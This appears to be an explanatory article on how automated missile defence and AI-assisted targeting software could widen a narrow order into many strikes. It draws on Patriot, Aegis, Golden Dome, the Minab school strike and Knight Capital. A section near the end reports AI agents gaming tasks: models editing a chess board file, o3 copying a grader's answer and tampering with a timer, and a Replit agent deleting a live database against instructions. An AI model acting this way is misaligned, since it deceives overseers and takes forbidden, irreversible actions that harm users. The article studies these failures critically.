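# How automated missile defence could turn a narrow order into strikes on many cities

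## What automated missile defence does with an order

Automated missile defence uses computers to find, follow and shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft. People either approve each shot or supervise a machine that fires by itself. Armies and navies have relied on it since the Cold War, mainly because a fast missile leaves a crew only seconds to respond. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of how crews and software share this work, Bode and Watts (2021) report that at least 89 armed forces have air defence systems. Most of these systems fire interceptors, missiles built to destroy other missiles or aircraft in flight.

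One fear about automated missile defence is that a narrow order could lead to strikes on many cities. In one scenario, an officer in a crisis orders a missile-defence network to destroy a single mobile launcher that has just fired on an airbase. The network's software, which can also pass targets to cruise missiles, matches the order to every launcher of that type in its files, including some in or near cities, and missiles are launched at all of them before anybody has looked at the list. In another, the network is told to stop one missile but fires at a false radar echo, and a nuclear-armed neighbour mistakes the launch for the start of an attack and retaliates against cities.

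No attack of this kind is publicly known. The failures that Bode and Watts examine, which involved the American Patriot and Aegis systems and the Russian-made Buk and Tor-M1, all ended with aircraft shot down. For a city to be destroyed, several things would have to go wrong together. The chain could start with a scope error (carrying out an order on more targets, over a wider area or for longer than its author meant) or an identification error (mistaking one kind of object for another, such as a friendly aircraft for a missile). Then either the software must have access to weapons that can destroy cities, or an opponent with such weapons must respond by using them. People and built-in limits must also fail to stop the attack in time.

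### The engagement sequence

An engagement, the act of firing at a particular target, comes near the end of a sequence that differs little between systems. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for the manuals of warship combat systems, lists the main functions as detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation, pairing of threats with weapons, engagement, and assessment of the result.

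Automated missile defence begins when a search radar detects an object. The computer opens a track, which is a running record of the object's position, speed and supposed identity. If several radars detect the same object, the software has to merge their reports, or one missile will appear on the screen as several.

The next step is classification, where many of the later problems start. According to Bode and Watts, the system calculates the object's path and speed and compares them with approved engagement zones, which are based on data about the routes of airliners and friendly military aircraft. Some systems also send out a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The operators consult their rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when they may use force, and then a person or the system decides whether the object is a threat.

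When several threats are in the air, the command computer ranks them by parameters that people programmed beforehand. It then assigns a weapon to each threat. On a warship, this step can be manual, semiautomatic or automatic. The launcher fires an interceptor, and the system then checks whether the target is still flying. If it is, the crew or the computer may fire again.

A person's order can enter this sequence at several points, most of them before the target has appeared. A targeting order specifies what may be attacked, where, when and with what. A commander gives the order in words, and a machine stores it as rules about which tracks count as hostile, boundaries around the areas to defend or leave alone, and an operating mode that sets how much the system may do without human approval.

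In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, separates weapons by whether a person activates them before or after the target is picked. A person picks the target or group of targets for a semi-autonomous weapon and then activates it, while an autonomous weapon picks its own target after a person activates it.

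An order to an autonomous defence system is a description, and the system acts on every track that fits it. The commander may have a single missile in mind, but if eleven tracks fit the description, the order covers all eleven. The commander's intention affects the software only if someone has turned it into a number, a boundary or a time limit.

### Two working examples: Patriot and Aegis

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. CSIS's *Patriot*, a reference page from a Washington research institute, lists 18 countries that operate it. A typical battery has a radar, a control station, several launchers and support vehicles. A 1987 US Army field manual describes separate settings for engagement, which can be automatic or semi-automatic, and identification, which can be automatic or manual. A crew can therefore let the system identify an object but still decide for themselves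 whether to shoot it.

The engagement modes differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode the system does not fire until a human authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless a human halts it. In both modes, the operator can still abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote that account. An engineer at one of the main contractors told him that the engagement logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, the first operational American system against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to defend against the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once somebody gave the go-ahead, the computer ran most of the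 battle. That made some sense where there was little friendly traffic and in a war where everyone would accept enormous risks.

Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners, friendly jets and stray signals. Hawley calls its automatic logic "brittle" in that setting because it handles unusual or ambiguous situations badly. Automatic mode is also mostly all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to adjust an engagement while it runs. The Army initially told crews not to use it, but they switched it on in 1991 because Iraqi Scud missiles moved too fast to manage each shot by hand. Crews were using it again in 2003, when Patriot units in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft.

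Software also changed which targets Patriot could engage. According to Norsk Luftvern's *The Patriot Missile System's Transformation* (2025), the original version dealt only with aircraft. Between 1986 and 1988 the Army gave it a limited ability against ballistic missiles through new software alone, partly by raising the upper limit of the radar's search from 25 to 89 degrees above the horizon. An instruction to "engage hostile tracks" now covered ballistic missiles as well as aircraft, although the launchers looked the same as before.

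Aegis, the combat system on many American destroyers and cruisers, stores an order in another way. According to the US Navy's Naval Sea Systems Command, it grew out of frustration with three earlier missile systems, Talos, Terrier and Tartar, which different teams had developed independently and worked poorly together. The Navy wanted one system to unite a ship's weapons, sensors and radars. Like Patriot, Aegis has an automatic mode for raids too large for human operators to handle. Work notes that both systems can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

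Aegis crews prepare for such raids by entering rules in advance. The naval term for these stored rules is "doctrine". The Department of Defense specification for ship combat systems refers to people inserting doctrine by hand to select and adjust the automated reactions to threats. In simplified form, if a track has no friendly identification, is closing on the ship above a certain speed and has come within a certain range, the system recommends a shot or, in the fully automatic case, takes it.

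This gives a crew finer control than a single switch. For example, the crew can require human approval to fire at aircraft while allowing automatic fire at sea-skimming missiles. But every condition is a guess about future targets, and a rule stays in force until somebody changes it. Rules written for open ocean would still apply if the ship then sailed under an airline route.

### In the loop, on the loop

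Patriot's semi-automatic mode has what is commonly called a human in the loop, meaning the system fires only after a person approves. Its automatic mode has a human on the loop, meaning the system fires by itself unless a person stops it.

In semi-automatic mode the crew must approve a shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stops it. This difference can narrow when there is little time to decide. Bode and Watts report response times of around six seconds for several short-range systems in automatic mode, measured from detection to engagement, and nine or ten seconds for Russia's longer-range S-400. They argue that approval under such pressure can shrink to a brief chance to object, whatever the mode is called. The mode still matters if the crew freezes, because a semi-automatic system will let the missile through and an automatic one will fire.

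American policy counts a system as an autonomous weapon even if an operator supervises it and can override it. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that can choose its own targets and fire at them with no more input from an operator after someone has activated it. Work points out that the policy does not require a human in or on the loop throughout an engagement, though it is commonly misread that way. The terms are still disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update as the Pentagon pushes AI into more weapons.

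The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets limits on design and use, partly to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The 2012 version, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, listed many possible causes, including human error, faulty code, jamming, decoys, cyber attacks and unforeseen situations.

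The definition depends on what people intended, so an engagement can be unintended even when a machine correctly carries out a badly written rule. The definition covers both scope errors and identification errors, but it leaves out part of the accident people fear. If a mistaken launch frightens another country into firing, that country's missiles go where its commanders intended.

### Why an interceptor cannot destroy a city

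The early Patriot interceptor carried a 90-kilogram warhead and could reach aircraft up to 70 kilometres away, according to Norsk Luftvern. The atomic bomb that destroyed Hiroshima released as much energy as roughly 15,000 tonnes of TNT, more than 160,000 times the weight of that warhead. Patriot's newer PAC-3 missile switches on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys the target by colliding with it.

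Interceptors can kill people by bringing down an airliner or by dropping debris on whatever lies below. But a defence system that controls only ordinary interceptors cannot flatten a town, let alone ten, even if it carries out the broadest conceivable version of its order. It can only empty its launchers and create a lot of wreckage.

Strikes on many cities require someone to fire strike weapons, such as cruise and ballistic missiles, which are built to hit targets on the ground. The destructive power of these weapons varies enormously. A salvo with conventional warheads could hit many cities and kill a great many people without destroying any city. Destroying whole cities would probably take nuclear weapons.

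A defensive order can lead to strikes on cities in two ways. One is through command software shared by defensive and offensive weapons. Defenders have a good reason to want shared software, because radar tracking of a missile in flight can often reveal its launch point, which strike planners need. If the same program stores the track, calculates the launch point and can assign a cruise missile to strike it, an error in the defensive part can spread to the offensive part. Whether the error leads to a strike depends on what separates the two parts, which may be a person, a different set of permissions or very little.

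The other route is an opponent's response, which could lead to strikes on cities even if the defence software has no strike weapons. A country that detects an unexpected launch may not know that the missile is an interceptor or that the launch was a mistake. Strategists call the result inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side's act looks more threatening than intended. The danger is greatest if the opponent is prepared to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles on a report of incoming missiles before any has landed.

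Some defensive systems share features with offensive weapons. Safeguard's interceptors carried nuclear warheads, so even a defensive shot would have caused a nuclear explosion. The vertical launch cells on Aegis warships can hold Tomahawk cruise missiles as well as interceptors, so an outsider looking at a closed cell cannot tell which is inside. The shared launcher does not let an air-defence rule fire a Tomahawk, though, because the Tomahawk has its own control software and needs a planned route to a point on the ground.

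### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the shield that the United States plans to build over its own territory, is the largest current attempt to connect missile defences. President Donald Trump ordered it in January 2025. *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein* (Guetlein, 2026), the programme director's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes a "system of systems" estimated to cost about $185 billion through 2035. *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (Arms Control Today, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to connect existing systems by 2028 to defend against surprise attacks on national leaders and attacks by smaller hostile states. Newer technology would follow by 2035, and the military is already paying companies to develop space-based interceptors. Much of this may slip, because a large part of the money for 2027 depends on a bill that the Senate majority leader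 doubts will pass.

The command software still comes first. In Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027* (2026), Guetlein called it a "glue layer" on top of all the other tactical command systems. A consortium of nine companies is guiding its development. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests checked the software and new links between sensors and weapons.

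On 14 September 2026 Guetlein told a conference that control in peacetime could be "100% human-in-the-loop", with more and more automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but object that this description does not settle who changes the level of automation. Somebody has to declare that the threat has accelerated. Somebody also has to say which shots the system may then take alone, what it should do with a track that could be a missile or debris, and what happens once an adversary has learned how to trigger the change.

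The case for automation is strong for at least the interceptors in orbit. An interceptor can reach a rising missile only if it passes close enough while the missile's engine is burning. Gopalaswamy and Dant argue that nobody would have time to approve each shot in a large attack. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, goes further and says the command system must make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

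An Army official has described plans to define what human operators do at each terminal in a fire-control centre or launching station, to prepare for AI and autonomy (Defense News, *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome*, 2025).

Gopalaswamy and Dant offer Israel's civil-defence alarms as a model, since a radar detection there can set off a warning in seconds under rules people wrote and rehearsed beforehand. The comparison is useful on speed, but a false launch may hit an airliner or alarm a nuclear power, which is worse than sending people to a shelter for no reason.

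Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* (2026) reports that the command system could also spread to American forces overseas. General Gregory Guillot, who commands the defence of North America, said in February 2026 that the same command and control would be useful to joint forces in other regions, according to Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *State of the Union Golden Dome* (2026). Defense Daily reports that Guetlein has likened the project to Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an older and still unfinished Pentagon effort to link the sensors and weapons of every service in one network.

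That comparison is the best public reason to take the shared-software route seriously, but it is a limited one. None of these statements puts strike weapons under Golden Dome's control. Guetlein was talking about interceptors when he spoke of closing the fire-control loop in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Guetlein Talks Golden Dome Priorities, Says Missile Interceptors are Feasible*. But forces overseas also carry strike weapons, and a program that sits on top of their other command systems would be a natural place to connect those weapons to missile defence. Whether it could send a target to a cruise missile would depend on permissions that the Pentagon has not described in public. Even for the interceptors, Gopalaswamy and Dant found that the contracts so far had paid for weapons, spacecraft and launches, but not the rule that connects a sensor to a shot.

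## How a narrow order becomes a broad one

A scope error occurs when a stored instruction covers more than its author meant. It can happen even when the sensors work perfectly and every object is labelled correctly. This differs from an identification error, in which the instruction may be sound but the system is wrong about what it has detected.

Suppose a crew wants to shoot down one hostile drone. If the software mistakes a friendly helicopter for the drone and fires, that is an identification error. If it correctly recognises nine hostile drones and fires at all nine because nobody entered a limit of one, that is a scope error. Better radar might prevent the identification error, but not the scope error.

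A single badly stored order can produce as many wrong targets as there are matches in a database, whereas a misidentification usually produces only one. This is why scope errors matter so much for an accident involving many cities, even though identification errors are probably more common in war. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification.

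### One launcher, forty sites

In an invented example, a mobile launcher fires a missile at an airbase at 02:14. Radars track the missile, and the defence software traces its path back to the launch point. The software numbers the launch 0417 and links it to one site in the target files. An officer then orders the network to destroy the launcher that fired.

The defence software passes this order to a second program, which picks targets for cruise missiles. That program searches a database of places that house this type of launcher, such as garrisons, shelters and repair depots. The database lists 40 such places, 12 of them in cities.

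| Field | What the officer meant | What the second program stored |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher type | Type K | Type K |
| Launch number | 0417 | Empty, treated as "any" |
| Area | Around the launch point | Whole country |
| Number of targets | 1 | No limit |
| Expiry | When the launcher is destroyed | None |

The defence software had a field for the launch number, but the second program did not, so the number was lost in the transfer. Without it, an order that covered one site now covered 40.

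A database search starts with every entry in the files, and each condition removes the entries that do not fit. The officer wanted the type K site linked to launch 0417. The condition "type K" reduced the files to 40 sites, and "launch 0417" would have reduced those 40 to one, but the program applied only the first condition and returned all 40. Because conditions only remove entries, dropping one may lengthen the list but can never shorten it. Missing information therefore tends to add targets, unless a programmer has made the search fail when a field is empty.

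The other defaults in the table allowed the 39 extra targets, though they did not create them. A boundary of ten kilometres around the launch point might have reduced the list to two sites. A limit of one target would have stopped the program as soon as it found 40 candidates.

All 40 sites on the resulting list house type K launchers, so an analyst who checks them one at a time will approve them all. The analyst could notice the mistake only from the length of the list, and 40 targets may not look like many in a big campaign. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

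The example leaves out much of the work a real strike requires. Someone has to plan a route for each cruise missile, find a ship or aircraft within range and approve the attack. At two missiles per site, the list would require 80 missiles, 24 of them aimed at cities, and the force may not have 80 ready. But planners can prepare routes to known fixed sites long before a war, which leaves less work to do before a wrong list leads to a launch.

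### Wrong coordinates and default values

A single wrong number can also send a weapon to the wrong place. Coordinates are especially easy to get wrong because people write them in several formats. A latitude of 34 degrees 30 minutes is 34.5 in decimal degrees. Someone who types 34.30 instead moves the target by a fifth of a degree, about 22 kilometres, and a satellite-guided bomb will fly accurately to the wrong point.

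When a program fills empty coordinates with default values, the error can be hard to notice. If the defaults are zeros, the target ends up in the sea off West Africa and somebody will probably spot it. A default that looks like a reasonable target is much more dangerous.

On 5 December 2001, American special forces and Afghan allies led by Hamid Karzai, the future president, were fighting the Taliban north of Kandahar. An American air controller on the ground called in a strike from a B-52 bomber but gave it the coordinates of his own position. The bomber dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on a hill held by American and Afghan troops, killing three Americans and, by one count, ten Afghans.

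The Washington Post reported the probable cause in March 2002, citing a senior defence official. The controller had used a handheld GPS receiver to work out the Taliban position when its battery died. After he changed the battery, the receiver restarted showing its own location, as designed. He apparently did not know it would do this and read those coordinates to the bomber.

That default makes sense for a hiker, since most people who switch on a GPS receiver want to know where they are. But in the middle of an airstrike, it replaced the controller's target with valid coordinates a short distance away, which the bomber's crew had no obvious reason to reject. The order then covered a place its author never meant to hit, although it did not cover more targets.

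### A description with no boundary

A rule with no stated limits applies to anything that fits its description. For example, Aegis rules written for the open ocean could also match airliners once the ship sails under an airline route. A no-strike list of hospitals, schools and other protected sites is one way to set limits, but it works only if the people or software choosing the target have it.

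Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. That November, General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in the country, described the military investigation's findings. Afghan forces had asked for an attack on an Afghan intelligence compound that the Taliban had seized, and the crew had received the correct coordinates for it.

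The gunship had moved several miles beyond its normal orbit because the crew believed someone had fired a missile at it. At that distance its sensors were less accurate, and when the crew entered the coordinates, the system pointed to an open field more than 300 metres from the compound. The crew looked for the nearest large building that fitted the description they had been given, and found the hospital.

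The crew had also taken off in a hurry, without the charts that marked the hospital as protected. When the aircraft later returned to its original orbit, the targeting system pointed to the right compound, but the crew had already settled on the hospital, which matched the description. They fired at it for about half an hour.

The crew at Kunduz mistook a hospital for a Taliban position because they had switched to a looser instruction. They had coordinates for one place and a verbal description that fitted at least two buildings. When the coordinates seemed to fail, they used the description instead, without the charts that would have ruled out one of the matches. Crootof attributes the misreading to confirmation bias, people's habit of interpreting unclear evidence in line with what they already believe.

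Software can also broaden an order. Many search programs return near matches when they find no exact one, which is helpful in a library catalogue. If a targeting program loosened its search conditions in this way, an order that matched no target exactly could become one that matches many.

### A stale entry: the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in the south of the country. At least six strikes hit a neighbouring naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian military force, and a seventh appears to have hit the school directly, according to satellite images described in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*

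The school building had once belonged to the base. AP (2026) reports that Iran fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, shows that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website.

The American target files still listed the building as a naval facility. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs the target database, and military agencies and commands are responsible for keeping each target's information current, as Newswav explains. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to press reports summarised by Human Rights Watch (2026).

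An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late.

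Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that the databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Senior commanders, rushing to supply targets for the start of the war, went ahead anyway for what two of Cohen's sources called "expediency". There was also an optional check on the intelligence behind a target, known as vetting, but The Decoder says it remains unclear whether anybody asked for it.

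The Minab strike counts as a scope error because the commanders meant to attack a military base, but the stored instruction covered a building that was no longer part of it. It also involved an identification error, since the files listed a school as a naval facility. No sensor had to fail for this to happen, because the missile hit the building at the coordinates it was given.

#### What part AI played

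American planners chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. It lets them plan strikes in a single program by clicking and dragging, and cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Maven contained Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. On 12 March more than 120 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had been used to identify the school as a target.

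Published accounts conflict over AI's role in choosing targets. The Decoder says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not create targets directly, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part, and Semafor's sources blame people. But EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus thinks a person made the final decision. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

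Most of these accounts could be true together. If Maven drew on files that called the school a naval facility, it could have recommended the site even if its reasoning was sound. A person who checked the recommendation against the same files would have agreed with it and missed the error. Semafor similarly says that human reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the entry unless they compared new satellite images with old ones.

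AI could still have made the accident more likely by producing targets faster than people could check them. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that commanders use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Staff with that aim have little reason to worry when a target list gets longer.

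#### The dead, and the word "mistake"

The death toll is still uncertain. Doctors at the local hospital counted at least 108 bodies by the end of the first day and thought the true number was higher, AP reports. Iranian state media gave about 150 the next day and later 168. Airwars, a London group that investigates civilian deaths in war, has the best-supported count because it is based on names. It has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Other reports give higher figures, with at least 175 deaths in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), about 180 in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026), and 168 children and 14 adults in Cohen, who cites Iranian state media.

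People also dispute whether to call the strike a mistake. Human Rights Watch says it broke the laws of war and was no "blameless mistake", even if nobody deliberately aimed at children. In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission concluded that the Americans had targeted the building on purpose and had recklessly failed to verify what it was.

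The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump told reporters in June, "I don't think it was us". Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

The UN finding shows that a scope error is not always purely technical. Commanders who use a database they know is out of date have accepted that some of its entries will be wrong, even if they do not know which ones.

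#### What changed in Maven

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more publicly available information, and staff must do more to review and update planned targets before a strike.

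These changes address the kind of failure that happened at Minab. A comparison with an online map or the school's own website might well have flagged the building. But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. If it flags a building, somebody has to enter the correction, and nobody did that with the analyst's finding in 2019.

The new checks would also do little about the invented order for 40 launcher sites, because they test whether each entry is accurate, and all 40 were. Catching that error would require checking the whole list against the original order.

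There is little evidence yet that AI makes targeting more careful. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or improved accuracy. The military has also been slow to learn from Minab. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a major strike, and that Central Command had restricted access to interviews with the people involved. A US official told Cohen that the formal investigation was meant to replace that review.

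### A loop with no stopping point

Some orders require a machine to repeat an action until a condition is met. If the condition is missing, or the machine cannot detect that it has been met, the machine keeps repeating the action. The best-documented example comes from the stock market.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, set out the causes in an order the following year. Knight had been installing new trading software on eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new software reused a flag, a marker attached to a trading order, that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. The flag started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

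Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It relied on a counter to stop once the smaller orders added up to the full amount. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. As a result, in 2012 the old function kept sending smaller orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became roughly 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades per order. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them.

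This is purely an error of scope, not identification. The customers had placed valid orders, and the software bought and sold the stocks they had named, but it did not stop.

Missile defence uses a similar loop. After an interceptor reaches its target, the system checks whether the target is still flying and may fire again if it is. If the software failed to register a successful hit, the system could keep firing at debris or empty sky.

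Unlike Knight's orders, though, missiles are in limited supply. Knight's software could create another order using almost no resources, and the market was ready to accept it. A launcher holds a fixed number of missiles, and reloading it takes people and time. A faulty loop could empty every launcher connected to it, but it could not fire 4 million missiles. That limit is reassuring for a small arsenal, but a country with hundreds of missiles loaded and ready could still cause a catastrophe.

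Another difference is that a missile strike can't be reversed. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by accident, though at a terrible price, and a group of investors rescued it within days by putting in about $400 million.

### Orders in plain language

In the worked example, a person filled in a form and a program searched a database. A language model could replace both steps. An officer would type or speak an order in ordinary English, and the model would turn it into a search, a list of targets and perhaps instructions for other programs. Software that carries out a series of steps with little supervision is usually called an agent. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon announced an initiative on such systems in 2026.

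Ordinary English leaves out a lot. "Take out the battery that hit the airbase" could mean one vehicle or a whole unit, since a missile battery usually has several launchers. "Make sure they can't do that again" might mean the launcher, the unit or every launcher of that type. A human subordinate would narrow the possibilities using the situation, military custom and a sense of what the commander would find outrageous. A language model can often do this too, and may do it well. But it has to choose a reading before it can write the search, and it may do so without checking with the commander.

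When a field is missing, an older program leaves it blank, which a simple check can catch, but a language model may fill it with a plausible guess. If the officer never mentions an area, the model might enter "whole country", and every later program will then treat the order as complete. Crootof lists hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent but false statements, among the new sources of error they bring to targeting.

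An agent that understood English better could still engage in specification gaming, which means satisfying an instruction as written while defeating its purpose. Suppose an agent must ensure that no more missiles reach the airbase, and its score depends only on how many arrive. Destroying all 40 launcher sites would probably earn a better score than destroying one. The broader attack would satisfy the instruction, and the score would not include harm to the people who live near the launchers.

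Researchers have found this behaviour in harmless settings. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to win a game against a powerful chess program. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game, and some changed the file that recorded where the pieces were to give themselves a winning position.

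In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described a related case in which it had asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a piece of code run faster. In one attempt, o3 found the correct answer that the grading program had already calculated, returned it as its own and interfered with the timer. When METR asked o3 after such attempts whether it had done what the user intended, it answered no ten times out of ten. The model could apparently identify what the user wanted, so a clearer explanation of the task might not have helped.

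Agents have also broken direct instructions. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted a live database containing records on more than 1,200 executives. Replit's chief executive apologised. The instruction was in the text the agent had received, but the agent still had the technical ability to delete the data.

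These cases show that a model can exceed a clear order, so a written instruction such as "one target only" is a weaker safeguard than software that cannot send a second target. None of the cases involved weapons, and they can't be used to estimate the rate of military accidents. Researchers often design such tests to tempt a model into cheating, and a coding agent usually has far more freedom than a targeting program would get.

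Crootof reports that Anthropic told the Pentagon its model Claude was not reliable enough for use with autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the model a supply-chain risk, which Crootof regards as punishment. The disagreement was about how the military might use Claude in future, and is not evidence that Claude caused the strike on Minab.

### Errors older than AI

Most of these accidents would have been possible without any AI. The controller near Kandahar had a handheld receiver and a radio. The crew over Kunduz chose the hospital by eye. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had the wrong location for a Yugoslav military agency. The databases of protected sites still listed the embassy at its old address, so the target was not flagged. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, explained this to Congress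 that July. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

Crootof argues from this kind of history that people should blame the Pentagon's targeting process before AI. The Biden administration had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, and the Trump administration dismantled much of that work. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told AP that staff there knew the no-strike lists were out of date, and that cuts to the office stopped the work of updating them. On this account, better staffing and a current database might have saved the children in Minab, whatever software the planners used.

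That argument is persuasive about the causes of the known accidents, and it weakens the case for expecting AI to create a wholly new kind of disaster. In Kandahar, Kunduz and Minab, each error led to an attack on one wrong place. No public case shows military software turning an order for one target into strikes on dozens. The only example here of an error multiplying that way comes from a stock-trading firm.

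But Crootof also warns that AI can enlarge old mistakes by letting each operator attack more targets. A large part of the reason is that software reduces the work of adding targets. Before such software existed, a staff officer who misunderstood an order for one launcher would have had to prepare 40 separate targets, finding images, working out coordinates and asking colleagues for help, and somebody would probably have asked why. A database search takes about the same effort whether it returns one site or 40.

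## When defensive systems fired at the wrong thing

A crew can mistake a jet for a missile even when its order is sound. In 2003, an American Patriot crew in Kuwait was following an order like "Shoot down missiles that are attacking this radar" when it made this mistake and killed two British airmen.

Armed forces' defensive systems have fired at the wrong thing many times, in war and in exercises, and several inquiries have examined these mistakes in detail. They are therefore much better documented than errors in the order itself, where the best example of an order multiplying comes from a stock-trading firm.

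### How a jet can fit the description of a missile

The classifier, the part of the software that labels each track, compares the object's speed, height and heading with stored limits. It also checks whether the object has answered the radio query used to identify friendly aircraft, known as identification friend or foe (IFF).

Anti-radiation missiles home in on the signals a radar gives off. They typically descend from a height, straight at the radar, and a rule for spotting them could be based on that flight path.

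| Condition in the rule | Missile attacking the radar | Friendly jet landing nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than 200 metres per second | 600 | 230 |
| Losing height | Yes | Yes |
| Heading within 10 degrees of the radar | Yes | Yes, until it turns |
| No friendly reply | None | None, because its transponder has failed |

The jet meets all four conditions, so the software labels it a missile. Raising the minimum speed to 400 metres per second would exclude the jet, but the rule would then miss any slower missile. A designer who wants to catch every anti-radiation missile in the world has to set wide limits, which also cause the software to label more aircraft as missiles.

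The first three conditions describe how the object moves, and only the last concerns whose side it is on. If a friendly jet's transponder fails while its movement meets the first three, its only remaining protection under the rule is that it will probably turn soon.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the second Tornado began its descent, the battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the crew. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired in self-defence. The interceptor hit the jet at just under 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

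The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, attributes the accident to many factors, beginning with Patriot's missile classification criteria. These covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the inquiry board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The criteria were broad because Patriot units serve all over the world and have to recognise many kinds of missile, as McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems*.

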